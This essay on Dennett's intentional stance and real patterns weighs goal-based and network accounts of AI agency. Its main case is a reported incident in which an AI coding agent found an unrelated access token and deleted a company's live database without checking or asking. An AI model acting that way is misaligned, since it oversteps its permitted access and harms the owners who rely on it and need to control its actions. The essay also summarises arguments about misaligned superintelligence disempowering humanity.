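# Dennett's intentional stance and the dispute between goal-based and network accounts of AI agency

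## The dispute over AI agency and the proposed reconciliation

The dispute over AI agency concerns what it means to say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts, and where to look for an explanation of what it does. Many writers on catastrophic risk treat such a system as an agent with goals. Many scholars who study the social aspects of technology treat agency as something that people, devices and rules produce together, or as a status that people grant. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) worked for decades on the more basic question of what it takes for anything to have a goal. His answer suggests that both camps could be right.

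### One deletion, two descriptions

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding tool deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The tool was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. When customers came to pick up cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident that day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Monday he confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*.

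Crane's post describes the event in two quite different ways. One is in terms of what the agent was trying to do. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that PocketOS keeps for testing, when it hit a mismatch of login credentials. It then decided, "entirely on its own initiative" in Crane's words, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, had not checked, and should have asked first.

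If the agent aimed to clear the mismatch and believed that the volume belonged only to staging, deleting it was a rash but intelligible step. Destroying the live data was not part of that aim. Crane is generous in calling the agent's reply a confession, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a question, and it is not a log of what produced the command. The agent searched for a credential and then used it, and these actions are better evidence than the apology for describing the agent in terms of this aim and belief.

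Crane's other description covers the systems around the agent. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed storage to be deleted. Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it instructions, carried out deletions immediately and without confirmation. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted with it. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive commands did not stop this one. "This isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API," Crane concluded, and blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes the connections safe.

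Railway published its own account, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that used the API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to choose. In both accounts, the deletion depended on several decisions by several companies. The same request would have done little lasting harm if the token had been narrower or the delay had already been in place.

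Neither author keeps to one way of talking. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and in the following sentence calls it a next word predictor. Crane leaves for a later post the question of how much responsibility lies with the model and how much with the systems people connected it to.

### Language models, agents and the study of technology

"Next word predictor" is a fair short description of a language model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it on vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting its numbers to give a higher probability to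 the word that actually came next. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or solutions that pass a test. This later training is the main reason current models follow instructions instead of just continuing a document.

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model together with a program that lets the model's output have effects. The program supplies a task, some standing rules and a list of tools, such as a way to read files or send requests over the internet. When the model's output has the form of a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop runs until the task is finished or a person stops it. In the PocketOS case, Cursor supplied the loop and some of the rules, Anthropic supplied the model, and Crane's company supplied more rules and the files, including the stray token. Philosophers use "agent" for something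 that acts for reasons, and much of the dispute between the two camps is over whether the engineers' product is also an agent in this sense.

In science and technology studies, sociologists, historians and anthropologists examine how people make scientific knowledge and machines, and how both change societies. One established idea in the field, the social shaping of technology, is that what a technology becomes depends on the choices of firms, governments and users, and on money and law, as well as on what is technically possible. This idea opposes technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. A scholar of social shaping would ask why Railway's website had a 48-hour delay that its API lacked. Abdelwahab's post offers a partial answer. Engineers had written automated scripts that relied on the API carrying out commands immediately,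 and Railway built for engineers for its first five years.

### What each account claims

A goal-based account explains what an AI system does, or might do, by its goals. The argument for catastrophe based on this account is that a system more capable than people, with aims that differ from theirs, will act on those aims at their expense. Its defenders do not need to know what the aims are, because they rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a text in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction, says that a misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity". Someone who reasons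 this way looks for danger in what the system pursues and in whether it would continue when people object. On this reading, the PocketOS deletion is a minor case of a system that continued its task past limits its owner had set.

A network account explains agency as an effect of relations among people, devices, rules and institutions. One source of this account is actor-network theory, a school within science and technology studies that counts devices as well as people among the things that act. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reach a related view through sociology and linguistic anthropology. They reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual, which they trace through decades of AI research. They argue that agency is relational and inseparable from social accountability, meaning who has to answer to whom for what happened. On their view, whether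 something has agency can change with the observer and with the legal or technical setting. They add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", since blame can then pass from the company to an opaque piece of software. Crane's headline, in which an AI agent destroys the data and confesses in writing, illustrates this worry, although Crane devotes far more of the post itself to Cursor and Railway.

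The network account makes two separate claims. The first is that many things jointly caused the deletion. The second is that agency is a status people grant as part of holding one another, and perhaps machines, to account. Someone could accept the first claim, as any accident investigator would, and still say that one of the many causes was an agent with a goal.

### Why the choice matters

People who disagree about where agency lies also tend to disagree about where the danger lies. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifesto-like texts: one by MIRI, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group critical of the large AI companies. MIRI locates the danger in the future system and wants international coordination to halt or strictly regulate its development, with an "off switch" in reserve. DAIR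 locates it in existing inequalities of power and wants communities to have a say over technology, including the right to refuse it. Andreessen sees regulation itself as the main threat. The comparison covers only one text per camp, so it shows how three prominent authors argue but not how common their views are. It also compares attitudes to risk, and DAIR's politics are distinct from a theory of agency.

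The two accounts differ less clearly in their policies than in their diagnoses. MIRI locates the danger in the system's aims, but its remedy is a set of rules for institutions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that grew partly out of worries about extinction, would likewise have imposed safety tests and legal liability on developers, but the governor vetoed it. The difference lies in what a rule is meant to achieve. A legislator with a goal-based account will want to know whether a given model is safe to build at all, while one who thinks in terms of networks will ask who connected the model to what, on whose authority, and who is liable when it goes wrong. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane mostly asked the second kind of question. He wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and tokens with narrower powers, arguing that written rules for a model are only advisory.

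### What the academic literature assumes

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how far research on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, considers such surroundings. On September 27, 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large academic databases, for papers that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 items. After removing 45 duplicates, they screened the remaining 188 by abstract and kept 110 that were in English and mainly about existential risk. They excluded another 29 after closer reading, leaving 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

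They found that these papers mostly conceive of AI anthropomorphically, on the model of a human being. Many measure AI against people in games and benchmarks, as a rival that will one day overtake them. Many also define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these rather than show how. Almost none discuss the chips, money, politics or companies on which any future AI would depend. The papers instead present AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent whose capabilities simply grow. One of the few exceptions is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical and economic bottlenecks will slow the growth in capability that others take for granted.

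The finding describes this body of papers, and generalizing from it requires care. Bareis and colleagues use phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how large the majority is. They concede that critical scholars seem to publish outside the two databases, which would make the network account look more marginal than it is. They also note that non-academic books and blogs dominate the debate over existential risk, so the corpus misses much of the goal-based side too. They are open about their own preference for moving attention from hypothetical catastrophes to present conditions.

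A further problem, more important for the dispute over agency, is that the review groups claims that AI will be conscious with claims about what it will be able to do, treating both as anthropomorphism. A goal-based argument does not require consciousness. Someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it is trying to win, without supposing that it feels anything. The review therefore gives good reason to think that much of this literature discusses minds carelessly and leaves out infrastructure, but it leaves open whether attributing goals to AI systems is a mistake.

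In one of the exceptional papers in the corpus, Leggett compares uncontrollable AI with the corporate market economy. Leggett calls this economy a machine that already manipulates individuals better than any human could, and says people have given it a single overarching goal, a return to capital. Leggett is a critic of corporate power writing about institutions, yet explains what a whole network does by its goal.

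### Dennett's proposal

Dennett held that an observer can predict some systems by treating them as rational agents and working out what they should do given their beliefs and desires. He called this strategy the intentional stance. An observer might predict other systems from their design or physics. Dennett argued that when the intentional stance works, it does so because the behaviour contains a real pattern, a regularity that lets an observer describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. On this view, having a goal means behaving in a way that shows such a pattern, so a goal can be real without being a separate component that an engineer could find inside the system.

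The proposed reconciliation would allow two descriptions of the same event to be true. One observer of the PocketOS deletion could say that the agent was trying to clear a credential mismatch, meaning that this assumption predicts its behaviour better than rival assumptions do. Another could describe the same nine seconds at a different level, tracing the event through the token, the API and the decisions of three companies.

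The reconciliation may change little. MIRI could accept it and still demand a halt to AI development. Timaite and Castelle could accept it and still object that talk of agents lets companies escape blame. If nobody has to change a prediction, an explanation or a recommendation, the reconciliation only restates the disagreement in new words.

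## The intentional stance and real patterns

Whether the reconciliation does more than that depends on what makes a goal attribution true. A goal attribution is an observer's claim that a system is pursuing a certain outcome. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how people predict one another's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires, and argued that any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way really has beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used rows of printed dots to explain what "really" means here.

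### Three ways to predict

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Dennett accepts the usual scientific assumption that the method works for everything in principle, but hardly anyone could use it in practice to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

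People take the design stance toward the clock when they assume that it has a certain design and predict that it will behave accordingly. They can do this by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives the mechanism. The design stance fails when the clock stops behaving as designed. To predict what it will do when full of liquid helium, for example, people have to go back to physics. The design stance also works on hearts, kidneys and stamens, which evolution has designed in the relevant sense.

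A person playing against a chess computer usually knows nothing useful about its program. Such a player takes the intentional stance and starts by treating the computer as a rational agent. The player works out what the computer ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The player then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants, based on those beliefs. If taking a knight would lead to the loss of a rook, the computer will probably leave the knight alone. The method seldom singles out one move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

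People constantly apply the intentional stance to each other, but its use extends well beyond people. Trappers apply it to mammals, and it lets us say that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump from lightning by describing lightning as something that looks for the easiest route into the earth but can be fooled into taking a worse one. The remedy was to offer it a more conspicuous route than the pump. Dennett grants that some of these cases are metaphors or worse, though the advice about the pump was still good.

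If lightning qualifies, it is hard to see what doesn't. Dennett gave the paper as a lecture, and he suggested that the lectern in front of him believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He disqualifies the lectern because treating it this way gave nobody any new predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and he had picked its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict their behaviour.

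### What a system ought to believe and want

An observer who could attribute any beliefs and desires to a system could explain anything it did. Dennett's basic rule restricts the choice to the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. It ought to believe all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Few people would believe a man who watched someone load a gun and later said he didn't know it was loaded. But nobody at a party knows the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, although anyone could count them, because the ratio doesn't matter to anyone there.

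The rule produces only true beliefs, so a false belief needs a separate explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A drinker wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he is in a bar, is a yard from the stool, and seems to see a snake. The PocketOS agent's mistake about the volume has a similar origin, since the credential mismatch really had come up in the staging environment.

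To attribute desires, the observer starts with a short list of basic ones that need no justification: survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation, and entertainment. The observer then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to those ends. Arguments from instrumental convergence rely on this rule about means.

Language lets observers attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from silent behaviour that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But putting a desire into words can also force people to make it more precise than it was. Dennett illustrates this with a joke in which a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. He warns that people who forget this distorting effect will come to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. The warning applies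 to language models, which will give precise statements of their aims when asked.

Stephen Stich, another American philosopher, objected that the method assumes an ideal rationality that people lack. A child at a lemonade stand who gives the wrong change has beliefs about money, but they are not the ones an ideally rational agent would have. And if an observer is free to lower the standard until it fits whatever people do, we learn nothing by calling them rational. Dennett does start from perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. He also accepts that the method gives no clear answer about what a confused or self-deceived person believes. In such cases, he says, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has, although it is an objective fact that the method has failed.

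This answer works better for muddled thinking than for predictable error. Many gamblers expect a run of red to end soon, and an observer who knows this can forecast their bets. But that observer is using information about how people are built, and so has partly moved to the design stance. Stich's objection therefore leaves the intentional stance usable but shows that it seldom works alone, even with human beings.

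### What a perfect physicist would miss

An engineer can understand a thermostat completely without attributing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, so they never need the intentional stance. If beliefs are only a convenience for observers who cannot do the physics, the Martians could reasonably say that people have none.

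Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. Indefinitely many other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians would miss what all these movements have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that various devices can serve as a spark plug hasn't understood the engine.

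He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after computing the whole route, including the braking at an intersection that prevents a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knew none of these details.

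A defender of the Martians could say that they can calculate the alternatives too, and so would have a complete list of what happens to the market under each possible movement of the broker's hand. But without the idea of an order for shares, they would have no reason to list those movements separately from the movements of a broker scratching an ear. This is a modest omission, but what they miss is a feature of the world, not of the observer's limitations. Dennett says that observers decide freely whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

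### Thermostats, vending machines and "as if" beliefs

John Searle, a well-known critic of this approach, distinguished intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, from "as if" intentionality. A thirsty gardener may call a lawn thirsty, but the lawn only behaves as if it were. Searle objected that a theory without this distinction makes everything mental, because even water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom.

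Dennett offers a gradual scale in place of Searle's line. At the bottom is a simple thermostat, which has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it can "believe" that some unnamed thing is too F or too G, because an engineer could connect the same mechanism to a water tank or a train and have it regulate volume or speed. Suppose the engineer gives it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without reorganisation. Eventually heating this room is practically the only job left, and Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room. He sees no single point between the thermostat and a human being at which belief suddenly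 appears.

Searle's supporters can answer that a richer device only gives a more elaborate performance. They think something beyond the pattern of behaviour and its links to the world separates a believer from a convincing imitation. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) call this a belief in "original" intentionality, which minds have and artefacts can only derive from them. Their test case is a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas instead, since the Panamanian coins minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but an American quarter now counts as a slug, because the owners' purposes alone determine what the machine's internal state means.

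Most people will accept that about a vending machine. Dennett made the same claim about human beings, with natural selection in place of the owners. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett rejects the comparison in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He points out that people were attributing thoughts to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. He also thinks the machine is too simple to teach us anything about error. He prefers the example of an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes gets a piece of windblown bark. If it has other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, an observer can conclude that it was after flies and made a mistake, without asking what its ancestors evolved to do or what any owner intended.

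Ned Block objects to using behaviour as evidence in the first place. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and, at each turn, looks up a reply that continues one of them. It would talk as intelligently as a person without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. It seems to be a believer on Dennett's definition, because the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

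A machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation could not be built. If every remark allows only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 100 remarks can take 10^100 courses, and the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. Dennett uses this kind of combinatorial explosion to argue that his test is more demanding than it looks, because anything that passes it in the real world must produce its behaviour from compact and flexible internal principles. Block could reply that an impossible machine still refutes a definition. But the machine gives no reason to distrust the method for anything an engineer could build, including a language model, whose billions of parameters are far too few to store a reply for every conversation.

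### Five black bars

Dennett makes the idea of a pattern more precise with six small pictures, which he calls frames. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars with white gaps between them. It also added random noise, from 1% in the cleanest frame to 50% in the worst. The bars are obvious at 1% but invisible at 50%, where readers have to take Dennett's word that the same program produced the frame.

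To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett asks how much information it would take to send a frame. The sender can always transmit the bit map, which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. Some frames can be sent in a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ...". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself. Dennett draws on this definition to say that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

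To see how noise affects the length of the description, suppose it reverses each dot with a fixed probability p. Numbering a dot between 1 and 900 takes ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions needs about 9,000p bits. A more efficient code can be shorter, but information theory sets a lower limit of 900 × H(p) bits on its average length, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In both cases the sender also needs a few bits to state the rule about ten black and ten white.

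| Noise | Average number of exceptions | Bits for a plain list | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

At 1% noise, the bars save more than 800 bits. At 50% they save nothing, because a dot inside a bar is as likely to be white as black, so knowing where the bars are doesn't help predict its colour. The message would be slightly longer than the bit map, because it would also include the rule for drawing the bars. Between these noise levels, the saving depends on the code. A plain list of exceptions stops being worthwhile at 10% noise, while a good code still gives a small saving at 33%. This is why the definition of a real pattern has to include descriptions that nobody has thought of.

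Dennett argues that transmitting only a frame's name, such as "F", would not compress it, because a name is useful only within a system that names all possible frames, and such a system needs names 900 bits long. He also stresses how easily people miss patterns. If one of the moderately noisy frames were converted into hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone could tell it from a random string. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random.

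Often the receiver does not need an exact copy. "Bars with 25% noise" is enough for some purposes, and just "bars" for others. *Computational Mechanics* credits Dennett with apparently being the first to make such error-tolerant predictors central to an account of what patterns are. It describes these predictors as gaining a lot of simplicity for a small loss of accuracy. The intentional stance involves the same tradeoff. A prediction that a trader will not buy utilities today is valuable because it leaves out nearly everything the trader will do.

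*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) applies the idea to AI by treating the training of a model as a search for real patterns in data. Someone who attributes a goal to an AI system is instead looking for a pattern in the system's behaviour. A system could be very good at picking up patterns in data even if its own behaviour fits no particular goal.

### Chess on a grid

Dennett uses the Game of Life to connect patterns of dots with systems that play chess. The game, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. These rules are the entire physics of this world, so anyone who applies them patiently can predict every future state with certainty.

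Yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about larger shapes. A group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the plane, although no individual cell moves. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions about these shapes are quick to make but hold only if nothing interferes, since stray debris can wreck an eater. An engineer could in principle build a general-purpose computer from such shapes. It would take up about 10^13 cells, so a screen showing it at one cell per millimetre would be about three kilometres across. The computer could run a chess program.

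An observer who knows this can predict the next move by asking what white's best move is, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly. But the physical stance already gives perfect predictions here, so the intentional stance does more than fill gaps in our knowledge of the physics, and the pattern it picks out exists in the cells.

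### Five views of the same success

Philosophers have mostly agreed that attributing beliefs and desires predicts human behaviour well, but they disagree about why. Dennett orders five positions by how realist they are about beliefs and places his own, which he calls mild realism, in the middle.

At one end is Jerry Fodor, whose view Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". For Fodor, beliefs are formulas in a language of thought, written in the brain as definitely as a program is stored in a computer. On his view, behaviour looks roughly rational because a clean internal process produces it and accidents blur the result, just as noise spoiled the black bars that a clean program had printed. Dennett thinks this may be true, but that the success of the intentional stance does not prove it. He produced another set of frames from blurred clusters of dots, then ran a simple routine that reset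 the dots' colours according to those of their neighbours. Sharp-looking bars emerged, although he had given no instruction to print bars. Many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, might produce an orderly pattern in behaviour in a similar way.

Paul Churchland, at the opposite end, expects neuroscience to find a far better pattern, and people then to stop counting beliefs among the things that exist. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may also take much more work to use, and that nobody will want one that is hardly shorter than the bit map. Richard Rorty shares some of Churchland's doubts about beliefs, but he thinks the pattern exists in the minds of the people who see it. Dennett objects that astrologers also see patterns everywhere, and that although people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

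Donald Davidson, like Dennett, ties the reality of beliefs to patterns in what people do. But Davidson holds that two correct interpretations of a person differ no more than the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales do, while Dennett thinks they can differ much more.

Dennett argues that beliefs affect behaviour and don't merely summarise it, even under mild realism. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people read English, and changing its meaning will alter the size of the crowd more predictably than changing its typeface. In his view, if we can predict what happens when the meaning changes, the meaning is a cause, even if meaning appears in no law of physics. A goal can be a cause in the same sense. An investigator could therefore establish an AI system's goal by experiment without first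 locating it among the system's billions of numbers, whereas a follower of Fodor would want to find it there.

### Two observers, two patterns

In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with a lower error rate. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, with less work and more bets. Both patterns are real because both men make money by using them.

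The case becomes harder when Brown and Jones interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of what she believes and wants agree in outline but differ in some details, and sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown might predict that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett thinks that even if she does, this is not enough to conclude that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Brown may have been wrong on other occasions when Jones was right, and if neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account, the two accounts may remain equally good over the long run. Davidson's comparison to temperature scales does not cover this case, because switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction.

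Dennett concedes that someone who looked closely enough at the last moments could predict the outcome, but that person would have switched to the design or physical stance. He also insists that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that can be saved only by supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil.

So two equally good accounts of one person are possible, but Dennett gives no real example, and in *True Believers* he had called radically different interpretations practically negligible for human beings. The same may not be true of AI systems, which people have had much less practice interpreting. Jones and Brown also both take the intentional stance towards Ella, so their case does not show that an explanation by goals can be true alongside one that mentions no goals. That depends on whether different levels of description can coexist.

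### Bennett's unity condition

Dennett accepts thermostats as the simplest intentional systems. Bennett thinks that this lost Dennett a good deal of support and that Dennett could have excluded them. Bennett proposes a unity condition, under which an observer may attribute beliefs and desires only when they unite episodes of behavior that would otherwise have nothing in common.

He illustrates this with a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and saying that the creature wants food and thinks it has found some adds nothing to this description. Another animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, in response to sounds on one occasion and smells on another. No single physical description covers all its movements or all the stimuli. In each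 situation the animal could do something to get food, and each movement was a way of getting it. This is what the cases have in common, so an observer needs the idea of food-seeking to describe the data at all.

Animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the condition a little. The situation only has to resemble, to an animal with those senses, situations in which it could get food, and the movement only has to be one that would probably have worked in those situations.

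We still need a reason to base predictions on any of this. Suppose that the animal has never dug for food while anyone was watching, and now it can get food only by digging. Its record of running and climbing is not by itself a reason to expect it to dig. Bennett finds two possible reasons. Evolution may have kept a collection of mechanisms in the animal because together they made its ancestors good at getting food. Or the animal may learn, in which case it has probably picked up tricks that the observer has not seen. Developers who train a model by rewarding success also give it a history of learning, although the model may come to pursue something other than what they reward.

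By this standard, a single deletion is weak evidence of a goal. To show that the PocketOS agent had the goal of finishing its task, an observer would need to see it get past a range of obstacles, such as a missing permission or a broken link, by different means. If it responded to every kind of error by deleting something, a crude habit would explain its behaviour better than a goal.

*Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett, 1993) concentrates on evolution in replying to Bennett, but the two men have similar views on unity. Dennett's example of the broker's order already involves many movements that only an intentional description brings together, and Bennett says that nobody had put the idea more clearly. Bennett also admits that unity comes in degrees. He objects that Dennett treated unity as a reason for finding a system interesting, when he should have made it a condition for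 calling the system an agent. Bennett's stricter version is more useful for studying AI because researchers can use it to decide which experiments to run.

### How much of the pattern the interpreter supplies

One weakness of the Game of Life chess player example is that an observer must decide which arrangements of cells count as a bishop or a queen before predicting the player's next move. With a sufficiently complicated scheme, an observer could find a game of chess in the molecules of a brick wall, but the chess would come entirely from the scheme. Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science, proposed a test for this problem in his 2021 paper *Really Real Patterns*. As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

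Millhouse measures complexity by the length of the computer program needed to translate a system's physical states into the states of the model. The program is short if the physical states that count as one state of the model resemble each other and differ from the rest. For a brick wall, the program would have to list the molecules' positions case by case, and could be as long as a record of the game. The Santa Fe Institute gives a real example of over-interpretation. To warn their colleagues, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got a signal that seemed to correlate with thinking about other people's perspectives.

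Dennett already excluded the lectern for a similar reason. Millhouse adds a way to compare less absurd cases. Two researchers may both predict an AI agent's behaviour by attributing a goal to it, but one can name the goal in a sentence while the other needs a page of special conditions about what counts as pursuing it. On Millhouse's test, the second attribution has a weaker claim to be true, even if it fits the observed behaviour slightly better.

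McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any such test can work. He observes that scientists constantly split the same data into pattern and noise in different ways. Measurements of sea height show a flattened sphere, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation. They also show hills and valleys of around 150 metres, which come from variations in gravity, and local differences due to wind and tides. A scientist studying one of these patterns treats the others as noise. Mathematically, an observer can pick any series, subtract it from the data and call the remainder noise.

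He argues that compression is not a reliable test of whether a pattern is real. Suppose one pattern in a set of measurements has a genuine cause, another has none, and the genuine one gives the shortest description. An experimenter could leave its cause alone and change the other influences until the bogus pattern gave the shortest description, and compression would then pick out the wrong one. He thinks prediction is no better as a test, because a pattern that fails in new data is still present in them, but with more noise. So either no pattern is real or all of them are, and he concludes that all are.

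McAllister also rejects the stricter definition that the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed in 2007. They require that a real pattern support predictions and that no simpler pattern do the same job. He objects that this allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that they give no reason to think the world has so few. Under their rule, Jones and Brown would also have to decide which of them was right.

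McAllister's chapter appears in a volume on real patterns. Dennett had planned to write a short response to every contributor but died before he could, as one of the volume's editors recalls in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Dennett could have replied that McAllister counts any series that one can subtract from the data as a pattern, whereas his own patterns have to make the description shorter, and most such series would make it longer. McAllister also asks which patterns reveal a separate cause in the world, but someone who attributes a goal to a chess program claims only that the attribution will help others predict its moves.

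The surviving part of the argument is that a pattern can be useful in one set of data and useless in another. A goal that summarises well what an AI agent did in a hundred tests may predict its behaviour poorly when the tools, users and rules are different. An honest account of an agent's goals would include the conditions in which its behaviour was observed.

### Counterfeit people

In 2023, Dennett warned in *The Atlantic* about AI systems that pass for human beings. Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) quotes his worry that our inclination to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts", and companies can now trigger that inclination at will. He feared for people's ability to reason with one another, and he wanted developers to mark their systems' output so that others could recognise it as AI-generated.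 Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he called for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the marks, and for liability for any misuse of the products.

This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's earlier remark that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance. If they cannot help adopting it, only the success of their predictions would be evidence that a chatbot has wishes, not the fact that millions of people talk to it as though it did.

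A reader at Daily Nous asked what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat these counterfeit people as real. He could reply that he meant usefulness for prediction, and that a user who finds a chatbot comforting has not predicted anything. But some users do predict these systems well by treating them as agents. By the standard of *True Believers*, those systems have beliefs and desires, though perhaps rather thin ones. They must then be counterfeit because they lack something else that people expect of a person, such as accountability for what they say.

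## Agency as an effect of networks in science and technology studies

For some scholars of science and technology, accountability is what makes something an agent. On their view, a machine that nobody can hold accountable is not an agent, even if attributing a goal to it predicts its behaviour well. Others in the field say that even a door hinge acts. Both groups deny that agency is something an individual has on its own, but they mean different things by this.

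The field contains three different claims about agency. Bruno Latour (1947–2022), the French philosopher and anthropologist who did most to make actor-network theory famous, held that anything that makes a difference to what happens acts. Michel Callon and John Law, who developed the theory with him, held that a capacity to act is an effect of the people and things arranged around whoever seems to have it. Several sociologists and anthropologists hold that agency is a status people grant to some things and refuse to others.

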